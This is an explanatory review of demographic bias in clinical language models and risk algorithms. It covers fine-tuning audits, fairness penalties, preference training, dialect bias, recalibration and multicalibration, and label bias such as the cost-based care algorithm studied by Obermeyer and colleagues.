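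Fine-tuning made one phrase more dangerous, the mention that a child arrived during a busy night or weekend. When a case included it, the original model lowered the urgency 7.1% of the time and the fine-tuned model 10.5%, although a crowded waiting room is no reason to consider a child less ill. The nurses may themselves have assigned lower urgency levels on busy nights, but the audit did not examine their decisions.

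Like any counterfactual test, the audit also can't show whether the fine-tuned model's stable answers are right. The training labels were the nurses' triage levels, which physicians had often disagreed with. Suppose the nurses regularly gave too low a priority to children with severe pain from sickle cell disease, most of whom are Black. The fine-tuned model could learn to do the same and still pass the audit, because it would be responding to the disease rather than to the word "Black".

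### Better results on average, with gaps between patients

Local fine-tuning can also help patients whom the original training data left out. *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* (Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues, 2026) tested four medical models on notes from a cancer hospital network in Pakistan. The models had to find every mention of a medical problem, test or treatment. The researchers trained one version of each model on public US notes and another on notes from the Pakistani network, where clinicians had labelled 200 in total. The scores are F1, which penalises both missed mentions and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

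| Model | US training, US notes | US training, Pakistani notes | Local training, Pakistani notes | Local training, US notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| BioMegatron | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| BioBERT | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

Fine-tuning on a small set of local notes recovered most of the lost performance, but the locally trained models did badly on US notes. A hospital that serves several distinct populations would therefore need examples from each. GPT-3.5, a general model, scored 0.91 on the Pakistani notes without any local training, so good results there did not require local fine-tuning.

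Hasheminasab and colleagues compared countries and did not report results by patient group, so a model could score 0.83 overall and still miss more in women's notes than in men's. In *Diagnosing the Effects of Pre-Training Data on Fine-Tuning and Subgroup Robustness*, Moukheiber, Mahindre and Gao (2025) tested how well five models could find people's occupations in clinical notes, which matters because some jobs cause illness. Fine-tuning on medical text improved performance, but significant differences by gender, race and wage remained.

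*Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records* (August 2026) reports a similar outcome in models that detect stigmatizing language. Building on a model already trained for a related purpose improved detection overall, but the models still missed more of this language in the notes of gender-expansive patients (those whose gender does not fit the usual categories), who were also more exposed to it. A hospital that used such a detector to clean its training data would leave more stigmatizing language in these patients' notes than in other patients' notes.

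### Penalising unequal errors

Ordinary fine-tuning rewards a model for being right on average, so it can leave a small group behind at little cost. A developer can add a penalty for this to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × gap in error rates between groups

The weight λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a smaller gap. If λ is 0, this is ordinary fine-tuning.

Abulibdeh, Lin and colleagues tried a penalty of this kind on models that predict a patient's race from clinical notes (*Communications Medicine*, February 2026). Race is often missing from medical records, and without it a hospital can't check whether its other models work equally well for patients of all races. *Building Fairer AI for Health Care*, from UHN, the Toronto hospital network where Abulibdeh works, summarises the results.

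The penalty reduced the gaps in some models and lowered accuracy in others. *Why fairness in clinical language models is an alignment problem*, a post about the study by one of its researchers, reports that the models that started with severe gaps improved the most. Differences persisted between smaller groups defined by race, sex and age together.

The choice of model also affected bias. The fairest and most accurate model in this study processed each patient's record in layers that matched its structure, from sentences to notes, whereas most language models read a record as one long stream of text. Many of the remaining gaps between groups corresponded to differences in how clinicians had written about patients, and unequal group sizes could not fully explain them. If a group's notes contain less of the relevant information, a penalty can make training put more weight on those notes, but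 it can't add the missing information.

### Preference training with medical questions

Preference training can also correct a model by rewarding answers that stay the same when the patient's demographic group changes. Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024) built a method on this idea in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*. They first audited two general open models (Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2) and two medical ones (Meditron and OpenBioLLM, a medical version of Llama 3) by changing the race and gender of patients in written cases about pain treatment, referrals and triage.

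The medical models showed more bias than the general ones in almost all tasks, but the tasks differed by model. On ten questions about whether a patient needed advanced imaging, OpenBioLLM's probability of answering yes differed between groups by more than 15 percentage points on six questions, and by 35 points on one of them. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 exceeded 15 points on two questions each. Meditron's probability differed by less than two points on all ten, but it was the most sensitive of the four models to a patient's group on pain treatment.

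This doesn't establish that medical training caused the bias. Poulain and colleagues did not compare Meditron with Llama 2, the model it came from, and they compared OpenBioLLM with a slightly newer version of its parent. The children's hospital audit tested the effect of fine-tuning more directly, by comparing one model before and after, and found an improvement. The models in the two studies were also fine-tuned for different purposes. General medical training covers many subjects, while the hospital's examples all taught its model to choose a triage level from medical details.

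The correction method works as follows:

1. A second model, the teacher, answers a medical question that does not describe the patient's group.
2. The teacher rewrites the question to include a randomly chosen gender, race or ethnicity.
3. The model under correction answers the rewritten question twice.
4. A program compares both answers with the teacher's and marks the one closer in meaning as the winner.
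5. Preference training makes the winning answer more probable and the losing one less so.

For the last step, Poulain and colleagues used a method called SimPO with LoRA. For a question x with winning answer y_w and losing answer y_l, the loss is

−ln σ(a − b − γ), where

a = (β / |y_w|) · ln π(y_w | x)

b = (β / |y_l|) · ln π(y_l | x).

Here π is the probability the model gives to an answer and |y| is the answer's length in tokens. Dividing by length stops the method from favouring short answers. The function σ(z) is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and β and γ are fixed settings. The loss is small once a exceeds b by clearly more than γ, so training is driven mostly by questions where the model still scores the wrong answer higher or scores the right one only slightly higher.

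Poulain and colleagues report that this method significantly reduced the biased patterns they had found. It doesn't need people to judge the answers, but it relies on the teacher. If the teacher undertreats pain in everyone, the corrected model may learn to undertreat everyone equally. Closeness in meaning is also a rough guide to medical agreement. "Give morphine" and "do not give morphine" share most of their words, and a program that compares texts may score them as similar.

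Bias can also enter through the reward model, which learns from people's preferences and then scores answers during training. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) adds a fairness constraint at this stage because the people who compare answers may be prejudiced. The constraint reduced biased answers in three models without making the models worse overall. The test used general questions about stereotypes, and nobody has yet shown that the constraint works for medical advice.

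### Stereotypes that remain after the model rejects them

After preference training, general chatbots rarely say anything openly racist, but racist associations can remain. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models made fairly positive statements about African Americans when the prompt named the group. The same models judged people negatively when only their dialect suggested they were African American.

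Newer models are still biased against African American English. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China on texts in African American English and standard English. All 19 rated the African American English texts as less professional and their writers as less educated, and 16 also rated the writers as less intelligent. African American English has consistent grammatical rules, so the dialect gives no basis for such ratings.

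Preference training may even add to the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites work by Mire and colleagues in which reward models were on average 4% less accurate on texts closer to African American English and often scored them lower. Training with such a reward model would push a chatbot toward standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six models all gave a higher probability to a continuation in standard English, even after a passage in African American English. But when the models had to choose between two continuations, Gemma-3 matched the dialect of the passage 63.4% of the time, so the preference doesn't appear in every test.

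The pretraining text could also explain this, because it contains very little African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* puts the share at 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major collections. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) warns that training a model to give both dialects equal scores may hide the bias without addressing its source. None of these studies tested medical advice, but patients write to chatbots in their own words, and a test that only swaps "Black" and "white" in a case description would miss any difference that depends on dialect.

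Bai and colleagues (2025) used a word test to look for hidden stereotypes. They gave a model a list of words on themes such as career and family, and asked it to write a man's or a woman's name next to each. The score is the share of career words paired with men's names, plus the share of family words paired with women's names, minus 1. If a model pairs 80% of career words with men and 70% of family words with women, it scores 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5. A score of 0 means no stereotype, and 1 is the maximum. *Could you be wrong* (2025) notes that most of the models Bai and colleagues tested passed direct tests of bias but still produced stereotyped pairs. Bai and colleagues found significant bias for 15 of 21 stereotypes, including ones about disability, weight and mental illness.

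Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the test for those 15 stereotypes to see whether it helps if a model reasons before it answers. These are the average scores:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, then o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
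| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning reduced the bias by more than two thirds in the OpenAI and Claude models and made no significant difference in the other two. The OpenAI comparison used two separate models, so other differences in their training may have contributed. The Claude comparison is stronger evidence because Apsel and Jones used the same model and only switched its reasoning on.

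Reasoning did not weaken associations in general. Apsel and Jones also tested neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones, such as "cause", which often comes before words like "damage". Reasoning did not reduce the models' associations with these words, and it barely affected stereotypes about skin tone, perhaps because "dark" and "light" have many meanings unrelated to people. One plausible explanation is that the associations stay in the weights, and reasoning helps some models recognise and avoid familiar stereotypes. These models might still miss a less familiar stereotype, such as one linking a patient's insurance to how much pain the patient is in.

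Asking a model to check its answer may reveal some of this bias. *Could you be wrong* reports that when ChatGPT was asked to do this after completing the word test, it pointed out and explained the stereotypes in its own word pairs. But a clinician would have to think to ask, and the first answer would already be on the screen.

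## What recalibration changes and what it leaves alone

A hospital that can't retrain a model can still recalibrate its probabilities against recorded outcomes. Recalibration needs much less data than fine-tuning and can correct overconfidence, but it changes only the probability attached to an answer. If a chatbot advises a patient to stay at home, recalibration does not change that advice.

### Where a language model's confidence comes from

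Unlike a conventional risk model, which produces a probability directly, a language model produces text, so a developer has to derive a confidence score. If the model answers with a single letter or triage level, the developer can read the probability it gave to each option, provided the model's supplier makes those probabilities available. The developer can also ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree, or ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

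Recalibration can't make a model's confidence ratings informative if they barely change from case to case. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), models diagnosed skin conditions from patients' photographs and rated their confidence out of five. Across 318 cases, the models' average rating for their first diagnosis was between 4.1 and 4.2, and it hardly varied between easy and hard cases. A rule that converts 4 out of 5 into 55% would give nearly every patient 55%. That might match the models' average accuracy, but it would not show which patients need to see a dermatologist.

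### One rule for all patients

Temperature scaling is the simplest method. It divides the model's score z by a number T, the temperature, before converting it to a probability:

p = sigmoid(z/T), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Temperature scaling recalibrates a model by dividing its scores by a single number, T. For a yes-or-no question, a stated confidence of 80% first has to be converted to a score, in this case ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. A T above 1 moves every probability toward 50%, which corrects overconfidence, and a T below 1 moves it away from 50%. If there are several options, such as five triage levels, the method divides each option's score by T and converts the results into probabilities that add up to 100%. The developer takes cases with known outcomes and chooses the T that makes those outcomes most probable. Because T is the only number to fit, a few hundred cases can be enough.

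Temperature scaling can't correct a model that overestimates everyone's risk, because a patient at 50% stays at 50%. Platt scaling adds a second number for this purpose:

p = sigmoid(az + b).

Here a stretches or compresses the scores, and b moves them all up or down.

Isotonic regression finds the rule that best fits the outcomes without assuming a fixed formula, provided that a higher score never gets a lower probability. Suppose 100 patients score 20%, 100 score 40% and 100 score 60%, and 10, 30 and 26 of them, respectively, need urgent care. The rate falls from 30% to 26% between the last two groups, so the method merges them and gives both a probability of 28% (56 of 200). It can correct irregular errors that the other two methods miss, but it needs more data because the probability it gives each score depends on the cases near that score.

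### Why the same patient still comes first

Suppose two patients are equally ill and their notes differ only in one descriptor, such as "uninsured". The model gives them scores of 1.0 and 0.6. With T = 2, their probabilities change as follows:

| | Score z | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the descriptor | 1.0 | 73.1% | 62.2% |
| With the descriptor | 0.6 | 64.6% | 57.4% |

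If only one bed is free and the hospital gives it to the patient with the higher probability, the same patient gets it before and after recalibration, even though the gap shrinks from 8.5 percentage points to 4.8 and the model may look less biased. Temperature scaling always preserves the order of two such patients, and so does Platt scaling if a is positive, because both are strictly increasing. Isotonic regression can give the two patients the same probability, but it can't reverse their order.

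Recalibration can even create a difference in treatment when the cut-off is fixed. If the hospital admits everyone who scores above 60%, both patients get a bed before scaling, but only the patient without the descriptor gets one afterwards.

Temperature scaling also can't change which option is most probable. If the original Qwen2.5-7B always chose the most probable triage level, temperature scaling would not have made its answers any steadier in the children's hospital audit.

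### Separate rules for each group

A hospital can fit a separate rule for each patient group. If the descriptor lowers the score of everyone in a group by 0.4, a rule that adds 0.4 for that group removes the difference, and the two patients in the example tie. Group rules can therefore change the order of patients from different groups. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, describe a way to check the result by measuring how often a patient from one group who has the outcome ranks above patients from other groups who don't.

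*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day ICU mortality prediction* reports an error that recalibrating each group separately could repair. The paper's model predicts whether an intensive care patient will die within 30 days. Its average prediction differed from the observed death rate by 2.4 percentage points for Black patients and by 3.0 points, in the opposite direction, for patients whose race was other or unknown. The researchers marked both groups for recalibration.

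The researchers also found that the model ranked older patients less accurately. The chance that it ranked a patient who died above one who survived (the AUC) was 0.95 among patients aged 18 to 49 but 0.85 among those aged 80 or older. Recalibrating the older patients' probabilities with an increasing function would not fix this, because it would keep the patients in the same order.

Errors can also cancel out within a group. Suppose 100 women with chest pain and 100 women with abdominal pain all score 20%, but 30 of those with chest pain and 10 of those with abdominal pain need urgent care. Overall, 40 of the 200 women need it, or 20%, so the model looks calibrated for women. A separate recalibration rule for women can't correct these errors, because it uses only the score and so treats all 200 alike.

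Group rules also require the hospital to know each patient's group when it uses the model, but records often omit race. A rule for patients of "other or unknown" race would apply the same correction to very different people. Where race is recorded, the rule makes it an explicit part of the calculation again, as it was in the old kidney formula.

Recalibration also treats the recorded outcome as the truth. For example, if doctors test one group for diabetes less often, recalibrating to recorded diagnoses will keep that group's predicted risk too low.

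### Multicalibration

Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within many groups at once, including groups that overlap. Let f(X) be the model's score for case X, let Y be 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if not, and let g(X) be 1 if the case belongs to group g. For every group on the list and every score p, the average error should be zero:

E[Y − f(X) | f(X) = p, g(X) = 1] = 0.

Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied this to language models' answers to general questions, where Y is 1 if the answer is right. The basic procedure has five steps:

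1. Round all scores to a grid, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on.
2. Compare the score with the observed rate for each group at each score level.
3. Find the combination with the largest squared error, weighted by its share of all cases.
4. Shift the scores of those cases by the error.
5. Round again and repeat until the weighted error in every group is below a chosen limit, α.

If "women with chest pain" were on the list, the procedure would raise those 100 women's scores from 20% to 30%. It would then lower the other 100 women's scores, which were too high, to 10%. The procedure always stops in fewer than 4/α² rounds.

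That guarantee applies to the data used for fitting, and the rule can be unreliable for new patients when a group is small. If a hospital has 1,000 labelled cases and 5% of them belong to a group, splitting that group across ten score levels leaves about five patients at each. One unusual patient then shifts the observed rate by 20 percentage points. Detommaso and colleagues reduce this problem by correcting all scores above or below a certain level together, so each correction uses more cases.

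They also had to create groups, because the questions came without any. They grouped the questions by similarity and by a language model's yes-or-no answers about each one. These methods gave better calibration and accuracy than existing ones. A hospital could use the same approach to check whether a note mentions chest pain or an interpreter, without a separate field for either. But multicalibration covers only the groups specified, so a model can be calibrated for women and for uninsured patients and still be miscalibrated for uninsured women.

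### Good calibration with little information

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, November 2026) shows that temperature scaling can improve calibration substantially, though the improvement may mean little. The study tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Jais-adapted-7B-chat, a version of Llama 2 extended for Arabic, on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic exam questions. It measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen option.

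The study measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). This sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where n_m is the number of answers in bin m and n the total. The AUC in the table measures how well an answer's lead over the second-best option separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is no better than guessing).

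| Model and language | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56.1% | 94.8% | 0.388 | 0.068 | 0.734 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43.0% | 91.6% | 0.487 | 0.035 | 0.646 |
| Jais, English | 36.9% | 61.1% | 0.244 | 0.042 | 0.600 |
| Jais, Arabic | 30.8% | 61.8% | 0.308 | 0.042 | 0.579 |

Both models were badly overconfident, and scaling with a single temperature removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error. But Jais's confidence still barely separated right answers from wrong ones. In one test on Arabic questions, 98% of its answers had a scaled confidence of around 27% or 33%, close to the accuracy of guessing. A model that is right 31% of the time and has about 31% confidence in every answer is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to trust.

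The difference matters if a hospital uses a model's confidence to decide which cases a clinician should review. When Mariya kept only the 20% of answers with the clearest lead over the alternatives, Qwen's error rate in English fell from 43.9% to 9.8%, while Jais's error rate in Arabic fell only from 69.2% to 54.3%.

Mariya also tried conformal prediction, which returns a set of options chosen to include the right answer at a target rate, such as 90%. It met the target overall, but Jais's sets for Arabic questions contained 89% of the options on average, so they ruled out very little. It also missed the target in particular subjects. For example, Qwen's sets contained the right answer for only 78% of the Arabic surgery questions.

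These results don't show that Arabic itself caused the worse performance, because the two sets of questions covered different subjects and levels. Both models are also small. But *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that in general models, confidence scores in English were best calibrated at the last layer, while those in nearly all other languages were better calibrated at a slightly earlier layer. The researchers suspect that training mostly on English shaped the last layer.

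Medical training doesn't guarantee good calibration. In *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025), medical models were generally better calibrated than general ones on medical knowledge questions, but Meditron-7B was overconfident when its confidence was between 40% and 80%. More elaborate recalibration may help. *Trustworthy Medical Question Answering* (Wang, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) cites a method that accounts for how unusual a case is and that reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 60%.

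### Few tests by patient group

Few studies of medical language models have checked calibration within patient groups. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) says this check is needed before clinical use but does not include one, because its test data lacked patients' demographic details.

Conventional risk models are easier to check than language models. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* compared predicted with observed events by race and sex. Predicted and observed totals matched for Black, white, male and female patients, but the average error across individual risk levels, which the totals don't show, was somewhat larger for Black patients (0.015, compared with 0.008 to 0.012 for the other groups).

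In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) report the most direct test of language models. They gave nine models 2,364 medical exam questions, first unchanged and then with one added sentence about the patient's sexual orientation, religion or both. They asked each question ten times, shuffling the answer options each time, and calculated confidence from how closely the answers agreed. Ten identical answers counted as 100% confidence, and answers spread evenly over the four options counted as 0%.

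The sentence "The patient identifies as heterosexual" had little effect on most models. The table shows the results when the sentence said "homosexual" instead. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so a higher score is worse.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
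| GPT-5.1 | 89.2% → 87.9% | 92.7% → 91.4% | +6.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.4% → 75.4% | 91.5% → 91.4% | +10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.3% → 81.4% | 85.9% → 83.3% | +29.3% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B (medical) | 77.4% → 70.2% | 74.9% → 69.4% | +32.0% |

As Detommaso and colleagues point out, the Brier score rises both when confidence doesn't match accuracy and when confidence separates right from wrong answers less well, so the increase that Testoni and Calixto call a "calibration crisis" isn't necessarily all miscalibration. OpenBioLLM's confidence fell almost as much as its accuracy, and the average gap between them shrank. Its main problem was giving more wrong answers. GPT-4.1-mini is the clearer case of miscalibration, because it made more mistakes but remained just as confident.

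A group rule could lower GPT-4.1-mini's confidence for these patients, but it could not restore the right answers. In one case presented without answer options, GPT-5.1 correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to liver cirrhosis. When the patient was described as homosexual, it gave HIV as the cause instead, although nothing in the case supported that, and its confidence stayed high. Recalibration might lower the confidence in the HIV diagnosis, but it would not correct it.

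Describing a patient by two attributes sometimes lowered accuracy more than expected from the effect of each attribute alone. Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B lost 2.4 percentage points of accuracy when the patient was described as homosexual, 1.1 when described as Catholic and 5.6 when described as both. A hospital that fitted separate rules for sexual orientation and religion could miss part of this effect.

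The test used exam questions and did not vary race, sex or language. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* varied race and sex in a test on dental X-rays. Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence was 0.30 to 0.39 points higher for all non-white groups, on a scale of 0 to 100, and GPT-5.4's was 0.54 points higher for Hispanic patients. These shifts are tiny, and they don't show for which patients the original confidence was right.

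### Calibration and equal error rates

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a formula that shows why some differences in error rates between groups are unavoidable. It was written for tools that predict reoffending, but it applies to any model that flags people:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

In triage, p is the share of patients who are truly urgent. PPV is the share of flagged patients who are urgent, FNR the share of urgent patients the model misses, and FPR the share of non-urgent patients it flags. Suppose PPV is 50% and FNR is 30% in two groups of 1,000 patients, but urgent conditions are twice as common in group A:

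| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients | 200 (20%) | 100 (10%) |
| Urgent patients flagged | 140 | 70 |
| Non-urgent patients flagged | 140 of 800 (17.5%) | 70 of 900 (7.8%) |

Because the model's flags are equally reliable in both groups (equal PPV) and it misses the same share of urgent patients in each (equal FNR), the model must flag a larger share of group A's non-urgent patients. To equalise the false alarm rates, the hospital would have to let PPV or FNR differ between the groups.

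Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any cut-off. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the share of patients who have the condition, μ. It follows that

μ × (1 − average score of the ill) = (1 − μ) × average score of the healthy.

Suppose a model's scores are calibrated in two groups, one with 20% of patients ill and the other with 10%. If healthy patients average a score of 10% in both groups, ill patients must average 60% in the first group and 10% in the second. The averages for healthy and ill patients can both match across the groups only if the groups have equal rates of illness or the model predicts perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that the conflict remains even when these conditions only have to hold approximately.

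A hospital could keep a model calibrated and equalise one kind of error between groups. Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, found that the best way to do so is to make predictions worse for the group with fewer errors. The method replaces the individual predictions of randomly chosen patients in that group with the group's average. In a test on heart disease, middle-aged and older adults already had similar error costs, so the method changed little. In general, though, it would deny some patients an accurate prediction at random without helping anyone in the other group. Pleiss and colleagues recommend collecting better data on the group with more errors.

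Pfohl and colleagues tested training penalties on conventional risk models in 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient characteristic. Penalising differences between groups' predictions worsened the models' performance within groups in almost every case, and its effect on calibration varied.

Some researchers reply that unequal error rates need not be unfair. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that error rates depend on how many people in each group are far from the cut-off, even if the same cut-off applies to everyone. Obvious emergencies are easy to catch, so a group with many of them will have a low miss rate. The philosopher Brian Hedden makes a similar point with people who hold weighted coins. An algorithm that reads each coin's exact chance of heads treats everyone alike and predicts as well as possible, but its error rates will still differ between groups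 that hold different mixes of coins.

According to a paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Hedden's argument doesn't apply to most automated decision systems in use today. In triage, for example, no model can determine a patient's exact risk from the note. If one group's notes leave out important symptoms, its urgent patients will get middling scores and the model will miss more of them, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated. The group's higher error rate would then come from the notes, and better notes could reduce it.

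## When the recorded outcome is itself biased

Fine-tuning and recalibration both move a model's predictions toward the recorded outcomes. If the record misses more illness in one group of patients than in another, both methods train the model to underestimate the first group's risk. A check against the same record will then show an improvement.

### A correct model that looks wrong

Suppose a hospital has two groups of 1,000 patients, and 20% of each group have a disease. Doctors have diagnosed 90% of the cases in group A but only 60% in group B, perhaps because they test group B less often. A model correctly gives every patient a risk of 20%.

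| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| Cases on record | 180 (18%) | 120 (12%) |
| Risk according to the model | 20% | 20% |
| Apparent error | 2 points too high | 8 points too high |
| Risk after recalibration by group | 18% | 12% |

The hospital sees only the recorded cases, so the model seems to overestimate everyone's risk, especially in group B. Recalibrating each group separately removes this apparent error but creates a gap of 6 percentage points in predicted risk between two groups that are equally ill. If the hospital then invites everyone with a predicted risk above 15% for a check-up, it invites all of group A and nobody from group B.

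In this case, a single rule for all patients would do less harm than separate rules for each group. It would lower the estimates for both groups to 15%, the overall recorded rate, which is too low but equal. Separate rules fit the record more closely, so they also reproduce more of its errors.

Fine-tuning has the same effect. The model predicts 1,000 × 0.20 = 200 cases in group B, 80 more than the 120 recorded, so training lowers the estimates until they average 12%. More records of the same kind would not help. In the experiments reported in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), label bias damaged fairness considerably more than a shortage of examples from the disadvantaged group did.

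Comparing error rates can mislead the hospital too. A perfect model would flag all 200 ill patients in each group, but when judged against the record, it would seem to raise 20 false alarms in group A and 80 in group B. A training penalty for unequal false alarms would push the model to miss real cases in group B.

Recorded diagnoses alone can't show how many cases doctors missed. A recorded rate of 12% could mean that 12% of the group are ill and doctors found every case, or that 24% are ill and doctors found half. Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, call the problem unsolvable from predictors and outcomes alone. They also note that about 30% of people in England with type 2 diabetes or high blood pressure are undiagnosed.

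A model can learn a separate, lower rate for group B only if it can tell the groups apart. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) tested this on medical images by relabelling 25% of one group's positive cases as negative. In some of the tests, the models mostly recovered because they applied what they had learned from the correctly labelled group to both groups. But clinical notes contain many proxies for race, so a model trained on them can fairly easily distinguish the groups and learn a different rule for each.

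### When cost stands in for illness

The best-known example of label bias in health care is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied such algorithms to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

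Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. For other patients in the top 45%, the hospital asked their primary care doctors to consider enrolling them. The algorithm calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims, which covered diagnoses, drugs and costs. It did not use race. Its label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year.

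As a forecast of cost, the algorithm was well calibrated for both groups. As a measure of illness, it was not:

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost among the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the cut-off for automatic entry | 4.8 | 3.8 |

At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients. The reason is that their care cost $1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. All of these patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues note that insured people can still lack transport or time off work. Distrust of the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients may also contribute.

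Black patients made up 17.7% of those who automatically qualified. To estimate the share without this bias, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients rose to 46.5%.

The researchers then trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

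| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients, to 26.7%. It also identified more illness but made the cost forecast less accurate. The 26.7% is not directly comparable with the simulated 46.5%, because the simulation used patients' actual conditions and the model had to predict them.

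The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. At the same scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with one that combined cost and health, keeping the same inputs and training method. This excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

That is strong evidence that changing a label can work, but the new label may also be biased. A count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses, so it misses undiagnosed diabetes. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the remaining gap is larger than 7,758 conditions.

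The algorithm was not a language model, but label bias doesn't depend on the type of model. Any model trained to predict cost gets a lower loss when it predicts cost more accurately, whether it reads billing codes or doctors' notes. Likewise, a language model fine-tuned on triage levels that nurses assigned gets a lower loss when it predicts those levels more accurately. Leaving out race would not protect a language model from label bias, just as it did not protect the cost algorithm.

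In KFF's June 2026 interview *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, Obermeyer discussed how far the health care industry has come since the study. Progress on oversight seems slow. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI*, Runquist (2026) argues that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the governance needed to detect inequity.

### Diagnosed diabetes and actual diabetes

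Researchers can measure label bias directly if they have a second, better record of the same disease. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) used data on 18,000 adults from a US health survey that asked participants whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with diabetes and also tested their blood.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model to predict a doctor's diagnosis of diabetes from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. They then checked its predictions against a fuller label, which counted anyone with a diagnosis or a blood test that showed diabetes. The model underestimated risk in every group, but most for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. The researchers suggest that unequal access to care explains part of this. Black patients, for example, tend to see primary care doctors less often than white patients with similar health, so doctors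 have fewer chances to find the disease.

Giving the model each person's race did not solve the problem and could make it worse. In the worked example, a model given each patient's group can learn group B's recorded rate of 12% instead of the overall rate of 15%.

But leaving race out caused other errors. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model on the fuller label without race, it overestimated risk for white people and underestimated it for the other three groups. Among people with a predicted risk of 1%, about 0.5% of white people and 1.6% of Asian people had diabetes. If screening is worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%, as the researchers assumed, the model without race would have missed nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit from screening, and recommended unnecessary screening for about 9% of white patients. Adding race corrected these errors.

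A hospital has to check the label before deciding whether to include race, because race can help a model correct for real differences in risk if the label is sound, but can help it reproduce unequal diagnosis if the label is biased. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also acknowledge the objection that, regardless of accuracy, using race in a medical formula may encourage the belief that racial groups are innately different. They recommend measuring how much a model without race would harm patients, so that whoever makes the decision can weigh that harm.

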